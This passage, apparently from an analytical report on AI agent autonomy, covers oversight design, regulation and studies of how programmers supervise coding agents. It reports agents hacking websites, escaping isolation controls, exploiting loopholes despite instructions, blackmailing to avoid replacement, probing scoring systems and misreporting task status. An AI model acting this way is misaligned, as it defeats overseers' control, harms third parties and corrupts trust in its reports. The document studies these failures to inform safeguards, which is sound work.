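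In *17,600 Actions*, the software company Docker opposes requiring human approval for every action, partly because of approval fatigue. As a compromise, it suggests very little friction for routine, reversible actions and explicit authorisation for actions that destroy something or reach external systems. In the invoice office, the agent would have free access to the order records, but new bank accounts would need a firm check.

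Docker also recommends automated checks on whole sequences of actions, since thousands of steps can each look plausible while the agent drifts from its task. Docker thereby accepts much of what Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi say about tired overseers, but treats it as a reason to redesign the controls rather than to limit autonomy in general. As with other automated checks, someone still has to define what counts as suspicious.

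### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Journalists have applied "rogue" to very different events. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) uses it for trouble with agents in ordinary businesses, while *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) uses it in reporting official security advice. A reader could easily assume that a botched customer order and the Hugging Face break-in were similar events.

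In *There are no "rogue" AI agents* (2026), the journalist Eoin Higgins argues that people should stop using the word "rogue" because it implies an independent decision to do something forbidden. He finds no sign of such a decision in a group of OpenAI incidents disclosed in September, which involved Australian and US government websites. When the agents had trouble collecting data, they used hacking techniques. Higgins thinks OpenAI could have forbidden hacking and apparently had not, so the agents broke no rule.

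His evidence for the missing rule is indirect, mainly a post by Sam Altman about a review of agents' internet use and press reports that the tasks were mundane. The argument also doesn't carry over to the Hugging Face incident. Bhushan distinguishes that case from AISI's because OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them, and those controls were a restriction even without an explicit instruction. There is also some evidence of agents ignoring explicit instructions. A forum thread titled *Agentic-AI/LLM 'misbehavior' or 'going rogue'* relays a press account of METR research in which an Anthropic agent used a loophole after its programmer had told it not to cheat. This is a second-hand report of one case, but one case is enough to show that missing rules can't explain every failure.

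It is harder to tell whether such an agent intends anything. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) suggests that people are much more afraid of a machine that wants something than of one that knows a lot. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has said that agents can acquire a will to survive, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton also thinks machines can want things. The incidents can't show whether an agent has desires, because it could take exactly the same actions without them.

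People also find it hard to describe agents without using words like "want". Peña, who recommends ordinary security controls, told Axios that an agent is "going to want to win at all costs". A manager can usefully read this as a prediction that an agent blocked on one route will probably try another, without believing that the agent has feelings about winning.

"Rogue" can be used in a similar way. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio describes the danger as AI systems acting on their own in potentially catastrophic ways, a description based on their behavior, not their motives. None of the 2026 incidents was severe enough to count as rogue by that description. Most people who see the word in a headline, however, will probably take it to mean that someone has turned against their own side.

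Dropping the word "rogue" would not make the incidents less serious. In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), Glyn Moody says the word unhelpfully describes AI agents as if they were human. But he also describes agents that impersonated people and worked together on a large scale, and he reports that worried researchers want AI development to slow down. Furze likewise argues that none of the cases involved a rogue AI, and that this is why they should worry people, since the danger can arise from ordinary use.

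Higgins also complains that some company statements shift the blame from the company to its software. OpenAI, for example, wrote that "AI agents in our research environment" had sent data to outside services when they should not have. Companies have also changed their descriptions of incidents as it suited them or as they learned more. According to Hermes, OpenAI first called the Hugging Face break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" and later "misaligned behaviour", while Google declined to describe its own case as misalignment.

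In *What do the latest "rogue AI" security incidents mean for businesses?*, Fabio Goncalves De Oliviera of Henley Business School suspects that developers also benefit from publicising flaws, because it lets them present themselves as responsible and may strengthen calls for rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. This is plausible, but he offers no evidence about anyone's motives, and a responsible company would also disclose its flaws.

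The complaint about blame is a fair warning about language but a weaker claim about responsibility, which doesn't depend on whether the software has intentions. In many places, a dog's owner must pay for a bite even if the dog wanted to bite. Similarly, a company that ran an agent, set its permissions and failed to watch it is responsible whether the agent is called "rogue" or "misconfigured". Some readers may judge a company more harshly for losing control of a "rogue" system than for making a configuration error. "Misconfiguration" can also serve as an excuse, because it makes a break-in at another company sound like routine maintenance.

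### Whether the agents lacked general intelligence

In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), Ken Archer, a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, a student at Oxford, make the more ambitious argument that the idea of a rogue AI is self-contradictory. They discuss the Hugging Face incident and a well-known test in which an Anthropic model resorted to blackmail to avoid replacement.

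Archer and Suhendra describe the fear that an AI will pursue a harmless request so single-mindedly that it will use any means to fulfill it. A chess engine is just as single-minded, but nobody fears it, because its goal never changes and every situation it meets is a legal position on a board. The real world is less orderly, so a system acting there has to notice when events have made its plan absurd and reconsider what the instruction meant. They think this ability is part of what makes intelligence general. On this view, an all-powerful general intelligence that carries out a command mindlessly is a contradiction, because it would lack an ability that general intelligence requires.

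Archer and Suhendra conclude that the incidents show the limits of AI's generality. They call language models "plot extenders", which continue a story begun by earlier text and cannot recognise that the story itself is senseless. They don't think a body or tools would change this by themselves. A bookkeeper told to clear every invoice by Friday might find twelve from a company nobody has heard of and ask whether the manager really meant "every". On their account, an agent can treat those invoices only as obstacles to clearing the list.

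The argument works against one kind of rogue AI, a brilliant system that misunderstands a simple request. It doesn't work against a system that understands the request but does something else, as an embezzler knows what the employer wants but steals anyway. Someone who can question a plan won't necessarily question it for the right reasons, or give it up when it harms other people. So a generally intelligent AI with bad aims isn't a contradiction, though it may be unlikely or avoidable.

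The evidence from OpenAI also poses a problem for the argument. Agents that study how the scoring system might catch them seem to have some grasp of their situation beyond the immediate task. Archer and Suhendra could reply that the agents were still extending a plot about cheating and never questioned it. But if any behaviour counts as extending a plot, no observation could show the theory to be wrong. A fairer test would give agents tasks that stop making sense halfway through and record how often they stop or ask questions. Even then, their reasons for doing so would matter, because an agent can learn to ask questions just to protect its score, as Cursor's did.

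The dispute is partly about what "general" means. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, by the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, uses it to mean breadth and says that AI became general as soon as developers trained large language models on unsorted text and began using them interactively. Archer and Suhendra use it to mean the ability to question one's own plans and take responsibility for them. A model could be general in the first sense but not at all in the second.

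A lack of generality would not make agents safe, since a narrow system with a bank login can still empty the account. Archer and Suhendra agree that the systems pose real risks. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) similarly argues that language models do not pursue the arbitrary goals that early writers on AI risk imagined but are dangerous in other ways.

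Their argument is also hard to reconcile with the view that better engineering will remove the failures. If language models can't question a plan, a more capable one will carry out the wrong plan more effectively. A person would have to notice when the task had stopped making sense, and a manager with seven seconds to look at each payment is unlikely to do so.

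## The view that institutions and design choices will decide

A fourth group of experts thinks the choices made by institutions and designers will matter more than the agents' abilities. For example, an employer decides whether a manager has seven seconds or seven minutes to check each payment, and a software firm decides whether the new bank account number appears on the screen. These experts accept that tired people approve things without reading them and that firms cut corners to compete. But they expect lawmakers, employers and designers to respond, as they did to earlier technologies.

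### AI as a normal technology

The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They think AI is a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they reject the idea that it is something like a separate species that will determine its own future.

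This forecast depends on separating three steps that happen at different speeds. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models, companies turn those methods into applications, and people and organisations adopt the applications. A developer might release a much better model overnight, but a software firm still has to connect it to accounting packages and find out where it goes wrong. An office that uses the software then has to decide who may authorise what, retrain its staff and satisfy its auditor.

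Electricity spread slowly for similar reasons. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, the benefits of electricity hardly showed in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

Safety concerns slow adoption further. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is useless for predicting it. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now more than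 two years old.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can control AI without matching its abilities. They distinguish capability (what a system can do) from power (how far it can change its surroundings). They expect capability to keep rising and want to stop it from turning into power. In a nuclear reactor, for example, some adjustments have to happen faster than any person can react, so engineers automate only those adjustments and people keep control of the plant.

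Narayanan and Kapoor see a limited role for having a person approve every action. In most settings, they think, the person would end up approving actions without really checking them, or a less safe competitor would take the business. They are also sceptical of relying on the model's alignment for safety. Options between these extremes include audits, monitoring that calls a person when something looks wrong, access limited to what the task needs, circuit breakers that stop a system at a set threshold, and actions that people can reverse. For example, an office could hold each payment for 24 hours, cap the daily total and freeze the agent if it hits the cap. None of this requires the manager to be faster or cleverer than the agent. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of such control, along with specifying exactly what the AI should do.

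This works best for limits that somebody can state in advance, such as a daily cap, and less well for ones like "don't pay frauds", which are hard to write down. The argument also relies on a prediction that few real-world mental tasks will turn out like chess, where AI has left people far behind. Mathematics now looks like an exception. Mollick reports in *The Organizational AI Gap* (2026) that a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which betting markets had not expected until 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a person using AI did it, which fits their claim that people and AI together are the right comparison, but that answer gets weaker as the person's share of the work shrinks.

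### The restatement of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* within months of first presenting their thesis, because the word "normal" had caused confusion. The guide reduces the thesis to a claim about cause and effect. AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when researchers develop it, so individuals, organisations and lawmakers have many chances to shape the result. They think this would hold even if AI began improving itself, because many of the limits on a system's power lie outside the system. For example, an agent that rewrote its own code would still need a bank to accept its payments.

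They also said that social effects are harder to predict than technical progress. Harm from chatbots that flatter their users surprised most observers, while the AI-driven election manipulation that many had forecast did not happen. They therefore favour resilience, which means preparing to absorb and adapt to trouble instead of trying to foresee all of it.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now call advanced AI transformative. This is a smaller change than it sounds, because the original 2025 essay used the same word for electricity. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace more than progress in capabilities, but they now ask more of institutions. The 2025 essay said that keeping control of AI did not require drastic policy interventions, while the 2026 essay says that adapting to AI will require "dramatic institutional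 change".

Kapoor and colleagues explain the position with a chart that sorts people by whether they take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its effects seriously. Many AI executives, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, accept only the potential and expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. Other people accept only the obstacles and insist that AI fit existing professions and procedures. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously. For example, AI may help discover new medicines faster, even though clinical trials take years. Defenders of existing procedures tend to stop there, whereas Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether trials could safely be made quicker.

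On this view, a rule that slows agents down does not automatically protect anyone. A law requiring a signature on every supplier payment might preserve someone's job without ensuring that they read what they sign. Kapoor and colleagues see institutions as a source of stability but also think they need serious reform. If reform is as slow as adoption was in their historical examples, the extra time gained from slower adoption of agents may not help much.

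They are confident that there is time, partly because of what agents still can't do. They report a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their early tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents produced. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve, which is sensible given how quickly other results have gone out of date.

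### Agents that advise and agents that act

If people can steer AI when they use it, they have to decide what to steer it towards. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel prize in 2024, described two rival designs in an essay. In one, the AI gives a person advice suited to the situation and the person decides. In the other, the agent decides and acts on the person's behalf. Project Syndicate published the essay on 28 March 2025, according to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *Two Models for Agentic AI* (2025).

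Acemoglu prefers advisers partly because he thinks people learn and find purpose by making decisions and living with the results. If they delegated most decisions, they would lose something valuable even if the agent chose well. He also expects an industry that builds mainly autonomous agents to automate more jobs, which he thinks would end any hope of widely shared prosperity.

His third reason concerns bargaining. Suppose a seller can supply a part for $80 and a builder values it at $120. Any price in between leaves both better off, and two people who expect to deal with each other again would probably settle near the middle. But suppose the builder uses an agent trained never to pay more than $85. A seller with no other customers has to accept a gain of $5 or get nothing. If the seller then buys an agent that refuses anything below $115, there is no sale and the two sides lose the $40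 they could have shared. Acemoglu compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, so an agent trained to win would never swerve.

The bargaining argument holds only when the other side cannot deal with anyone else and believes that nobody will overrule the stubborn agent. Most supermarkets already refuse to haggle, and competition between them keeps this tolerable. Because the stubbornness comes from training, a developer could also train an agent to settle. Using an adviser instead would not prevent a deadlock if the user always followed its advice. Acemoglu assumes that the person really does decide, but research on automation bias gives some reason to doubt this.

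The argument about human agency is harder to answer, but it matters more for some decisions than others. An office manager may lose very little by letting an agent choose payment dates, but more by letting it choose which suppliers to keep. Acemoglu still objects to how companies sell agents. In the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *AI agents are not your coworkers*, he calls marketing them as replacements for people "a losing proposition" and says developers should optimise them to improve human capabilities instead.

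Agents could share work with people, rather than only advise or replace them. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) proposes "white box agents" that show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties while they work, so a person can change the work midway. Most current agents show little except the final output. One cause is a shortage of training data about process. A developer can train a model on a thousand Renaissance paintings, but has no record of the sketches and corrections behind them. Programming is different because public code repositories preserve each step of the work.

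Unger and Narayanan imagine a world without those repositories, in which coding agents produced only finished programs that no programmer could read. They think such agents would have replaced programmers instead of making them more capable, and that lawyers, doctors and many scientists now face something similar. In the invoice office, a white box agent might show that it had treated the new bank account as genuine because the email came from the supplier's usual address. The manager could then ring the supplier before the agent relied on that assumption for anything else.

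White box agents would give a busy manager more to read, a drawback that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi see in explanations generally. The data these agents need could also be used to replace workers, and Unger and Narayanan note that companies are already racing to record how people work, often to automate the work completely. They hope that markets will favour collaboration, and say a small but growing number of businesses have turned to it after disappointing attempts at full automation. This gives their view some support, though a business that failed to replace its staff might try again with a better model.

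### Earned autonomy

A company can change how closely it supervises an agent over time. Under earned autonomy, an agent starts under close supervision, and the company relaxes its approval requirements as the agent proves reliable, basing each change on measured performance. It keeps stricter checks on actions that are risky or hard to reverse. Singapore's technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends keeping human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything beyond limits the user has set.

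At first, the office manager might approve every payment. After several months, the agent could pay known suppliers by itself if the amount matched the order, and the manager would review those payments once a week. New bank accounts would still need approval. If the agent made a serious error, the office would go back to approving everything.

The difficulty is deciding how much good work is enough. Suppose each payment carries the same independent chance p of an error. The chance of n payments in a row without an error is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives a rough upper limit on the error rate after a perfect record:

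p ≈ 3/n

After 300 correct payments, the true error rate could still be about 1%. At thirty invoices a month, the office would need ten months to learn even that. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 correct payments, or more than eight years. By then the developer would have replaced the model many times, and one model's record is only partial evidence of how the next will perform.

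A software firm could shorten the wait by pooling records from all its customers, as long as their invoices were similar. But a long record consists mostly of easy cases, so it shows little about how the agent handles a rare fraud. It may also contain unnoticed errors if the manager approved payments without reading them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend planting errors to test reviewers, and these would test the agent too.

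Earned autonomy also tends to be hard to reverse. Removing an approval step is easy, but restoring it requires someone who can still do the approving, and the bookkeeper may have moved to another job by then. Even so, letting an agent earn autonomy is better than granting it wide permissions at installation because the model scored well on someone else's tests.

### What governments and companies have done

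If institutions are going to decide how agents and people work together, there should be some sign of it by now. Governments and AI companies took several steps in 2026, but few of those steps specify how much an agent may do alone.

The European Union has gone furthest in law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (*Article 14*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that the overseers must understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for automation bias, override bad outputs, and be able to stop the system.

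As of December 2026, this duty does not yet bind anyone. Most of the Act's rules began to apply in August, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated this October, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for a list of high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Companies that follow such standards are presumed to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, only in October 2026.

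Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only gained time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and so wanted its requirements reduced rather than postponed. Someone who thinks tired overseers need protection now could also object to the delay, because it postpones that protection.

Even when it applies, Article 14 will not cap an agent's autonomy. Its oversight duty depends on what a system is for, and the high-risk uses in the European Commission's *AI Act* include sorting job applications, scoring exams and assessing credit. A program that only ranks applicants for a manager could be covered, while an agent that pays every supplier unsupervised probably would not be. For the systems it covers, the Act requires that people be able to step in, but not that they approve each action. A human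 on the loop could formally satisfy that requirement.

The United States has relied on promises from AI companies. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed with President Trump in September. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the accord isn't only about systems more capable than people.

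The accord is voluntary and sets no penalty for missing a deadline, though a company that did so would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. Its deadlines concern how companies govern themselves and do not limit what their agents may do. The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards, so some may start without a common standard to audit against. Still, outside auditors could find the kind of neglected precautions behind this year's incidents, provided the companies give them access and act on their findings.

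OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra had a more immediate effect. The company dropped the planned October release after the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Both faults matter a great deal in an agent, so this restraint bears more directly on autonomy than the others do. However, the decision withheld only one model and did not limit how customers could use the rest. OpenAI also wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, and no rule obliged its competitors to do the same. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

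Altman and Brockman want AI developers to agree on the limits to superintelligence that they called for that month. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which expresses how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

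perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Lower scores mean better prediction.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This can make a model a much better agent without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer could stay below the limit while its agents became better at working alone.

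So far the proposal binds nobody, and it would limit models' capability rather than their autonomy. A weak model with full access to a bank account would easily meet the limit. Still, two competitors have discussed a shared restraint in public and in technical detail, which is more than a general promise to keep people in control.

These measures don't match the normal-technology argument well. Narayanan and Kapoor say the best opportunities to control AI come when people deploy it, and they prefer regulating its uses to regulating its development. But the American and company measures target developers, and the European duty, which concerns use, is the one that has been delayed. Older sector rules may be better evidence for their view. In the Flash Crash of 2010, share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new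 circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far. These are binding limits on what machines may do alone, although they came after the crash.

### Whether competition will outrun institutions

The main objection is that competition between firms will spread autonomy faster than institutions can respond. For example, the European Commission asked for European standards in May 2023, and the first one for high-risk systems appeared 41 months later. Even at the slower of METR's two rates, agents' time horizons would have grown more than fiftyfold in that time.

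Narayanan and Kapoor reply that firms have long raced to cut safety and that governments know how to stop them. American clothing factories, meatpackers, steamboat companies and mines all skimped on safety because somebody else bore the cost, and they stopped when inspection, liability or labelling made them bear it. In a more recent example, self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo now leads the field, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these outcomes, though a handful of companies is too few to prove it.

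They offer social media as a case that went badly. Researchers still argue about what recommendation algorithms do to people, whereas a car crash can be traced to a time, a place and a manufacturer. Agents will probably cause both kinds of harm. Liability is much less likely to prevent an office from slowly losing the ability to check its own accounts than to prevent a payment to a fraudster, because the payment is easier to trace and put a price on.

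In the example of the two wholesalers who stopped approving their agents' quotes, liability helps only if bad quotes hurt customers. The second firm gained $500 a day by dropping approval. Suppose each of the ten bad quotes it let through daily also cost a customer $100. If the law made the firm repay them, it would owe $1,000 a day, turning its $500 gain into a $500 loss. But if the bad quotes hurt only the wholesaler, as in the original example, liability would change nothing, because the firm already pays for its own mistakes. Bringing approval back would then take a rule for both firms, or customers who cared more about accuracy than speed.

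Cost and slow adoption may also hold competition back. Narayanan and Kapoor expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be worth buying. Mollick describes companies that struggle to use the AI abilities they already have, because current AI suits one person working alone and organisations depend on people working together. However, executives tell him that a few teams of two or three people within these companies have become ten to a hundred times more productive. Their success is causing political fights and confusion about how to coordinate work. This supports the claim that the way organisations work is the bottleneck, but it also shows how much a company could gain by changing that, and approval steps would be an obvious place to start.

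Slow adoption is also weak reassurance because a process that begins slowly can still produce something new. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. The critic agrees with some of their policy conclusions, but for the opposite reason. The critic thinks that because AI is not normal, the West must keep control over its direction and must not slow its defences while adversaries speed up their attacks. That argument would itself add to the competitive pressure.

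Narayanan and Kapoor said it would count against their view if AI were adopted so rapidly that regulators could act only when it was too late, since this would make safety regulation harder. In 2025 they had seen no example of this in tasks with serious consequences. Programming at AI companies may now be an example, since agents there already write most of the code, including code for the next models.

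## Do people keep watch as they delegate more?

Programmers were among the first workers to hand large parts of their job to AI agents, and much of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from them. Coding agents keep detailed logs, which show when a programmer approved an action, stopped the agent or complained about the result. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on millions of interactions to examine how much people let agents do alone. It found that experienced users approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt the agent more often. That could mean they supervise better or that they now check only after something goes wrong.

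### How Anthropic measured autonomy

Anthropic combined two sources of data. The first was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build Claude models into their own products. The sample covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but Anthropic could not link the calls into sessions, so it could not follow an agent's work from start to finish. The second was Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, but only in one product that people use almost entirely for software work.

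Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, but the longest turns grew longer. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, possibly because the number of users doubled by mid-February and because people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

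The rise was steady, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic took this as a sign that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed, along with better models. It concluded that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its own staff's use of Claude Code supported this. Between August and December, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

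The length of a turn is a rough measure of autonomy. Turns get shorter when a model is faster or when an agent splits a job among several helper agents, even though nobody is supervising the work more closely. A 45-minute turn also doesn't show whether the user was watching the agent during that time.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

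Anthropic explains this as a change in how users supervise agents. Beginners check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong. Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and advises against rules that require people to approve every action.

The API data showed a similar pattern. People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of those on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that complex tasks have too many steps for anyone to approve each one, and that experienced users may be more likely to assign them.

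Across all the sampled calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73%, and only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible. Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none, so the true share of calls involving a person is probably below 73%.

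The figure for irreversible actions also offers limited reassurance. In a sample of this size, 0.8% is about 8,000 actions, and counting actions individually makes the final, consequential step of a task look rare. An invoice agent that performs 99 searches and comparisons before sending one payment would have an irreversible share of 1%, even though every job it does ends in a payment.

Agents can also prompt supervision by stopping to ask questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on the most complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases). This keeps some decisions with the user, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

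### What an interruption rate leaves out

Experienced users may have learned when an agent needs help, so they skip routine approvals and watch for trouble. A less favourable explanation is that they check less, so the agent gets further into its mistakes and they have more to correct. In either case, they would turn on automatic approval more often and could also interrupt more often.

Many interruptions have little to do with errors. In 32% of the interruptions in Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Experienced users interrupt 9% of turns. If they interrupt for the same reasons in the same proportions, they step in with context or a correction on only about 3% of turns.

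To choose between the readings, researchers would need to know how many errors nobody noticed. The figures in this table are invented. Each user has 1,000 turns with an agent, and, for simplicity, every interruption stops one error.

| Invented user | Errors by the agent | Stopped by interrupting | Corrected afterwards | Never noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 100 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Experienced user who watches well | 100 | 90 | 5 | 5 |
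| Experienced user who checks less and sets harder tasks | 300 | 90 | 110 | 100 |

Both experienced users interrupt 9% of turns, but one misses 5% of the errors and the other misses a third. Counting later corrections as well doesn't solve the problem. The experienced user who checks less makes 200 corrections in total, compared with the beginner's 80, and so might look more careful than the beginner despite leaving five times as many errors in place.

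A falling intervention rate is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's staff may have intervened less because the agent improved or because they paid less attention. The doubled success rate supports the first explanation, but Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and it could have missed the same errors as the staff.

The comparison between beginners and experienced users has another weakness. It includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start, so gaining experience may explain only part of the difference between the groups.

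Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it benefits commercially if customers and lawmakers accept agents acting with fewer approvals. It discloses most of the study's limits, including that experienced users may take on harder tasks and that the default settings pushed beginners towards approving actions. It could not see whether its customers' staff reviewed an agent's work later, so the API figures may miss some supervision.

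Nearly half of the API calls were for software engineering, where people can usually test and compare results before releasing them. Anthropic accepts that supervision may develop more slowly, or differently, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. A programmer who notices an error an hour late can often restore the previous version, but an office manager can't undo a payment that way.

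### What independent logs add

Researchers at Stanford University have since collected logs independently of Anthropic. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) analysed almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions that programmers had chosen to publish. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. As in Anthropic's data, most turns were short and a few were very long.

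Programmers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In about 46%, they waited for it to finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. Interruptions were therefore less than a tenth of all objections, so a study that counts only interruptions misses most of the correcting that people do. These programmers supervised the agent mostly by inspecting its results.

The two studies differ on how often the agent asks for help. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it, and were surprised by how far this fell below Anthropic's figures. Their sample consists of early adopters working on public projects, who may set different tasks from Anthropic's wider customer base. The two teams may also have counted questions differently. Either way, a manager should not assume that an agent will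 stop when it is unsure.

The Stanford data also give some evidence of errors that users missed. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the programmer saved to the project, a style called "vibe coding". This share grew from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. Users objected about as often in these sessions as in others. But an automated security scanner found 0.47 new potential vulnerabilities per 1,000 saved lines in vibe-coding sessions, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote the code together and 0.12 when people wrote all of it.

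The scanner counts flaws whether or not the user noticed them, unlike an interruption rate. When the agent wrote nearly everything, users objected about as often, but the scanner found about three times as many flaws. This is some of the best evidence for the unfavourable reading, but it doesn't prove that less careful checking caused the flaws. People may choose vibe coding for different kinds of projects, and scanners raise false alarms and find only certain faults. Baumann and colleagues are also unsure why vibe coders kept 65% of what the agent wrote, while people who shared the writing kept 56%. The agent's work may have suited vibe coders better, or they may have examined it less.

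Later review can fail because agents sometimes misreport their work. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a larger collection of logs, covering 20,574 sessions, more than a quarter of them from an earlier release of the Stanford data. They identified 16,118 episodes in which an agent departed from what the user had asked for or meant. In about 23% of these, the agent misreported the status of its work, such as whether it had succeeded. A programmer who reviews by reading the agent's summary could easily accept unfinished work.

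Tang and colleagues counted an episode only if the user objected in the conversation, so the 23% excludes misreports that users never noticed or fixed without comment. The overall rate of episodes fell over time, which could again mean better agents or fewer complaints, but false reports made up a growing share of them. About 90% of the episodes created extra work for the user or reduced their trust, without doing irreversible damage to a system. In software, at least, it is usually practical to correct an agent afterwards if someone notices the error.

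### What programmers do while the agent works

Researchers can't tell from logs where a person is looking, so some have asked programmers directly. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in the summer of 2025. They found four kinds of supervision: setting limits beforehand, planning the work with the agent, watching it run and reviewing the result. The programmers rarely watched the agent run. Most never chose to look at its reasoning, and those who did usually just glanced at it. Some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run.

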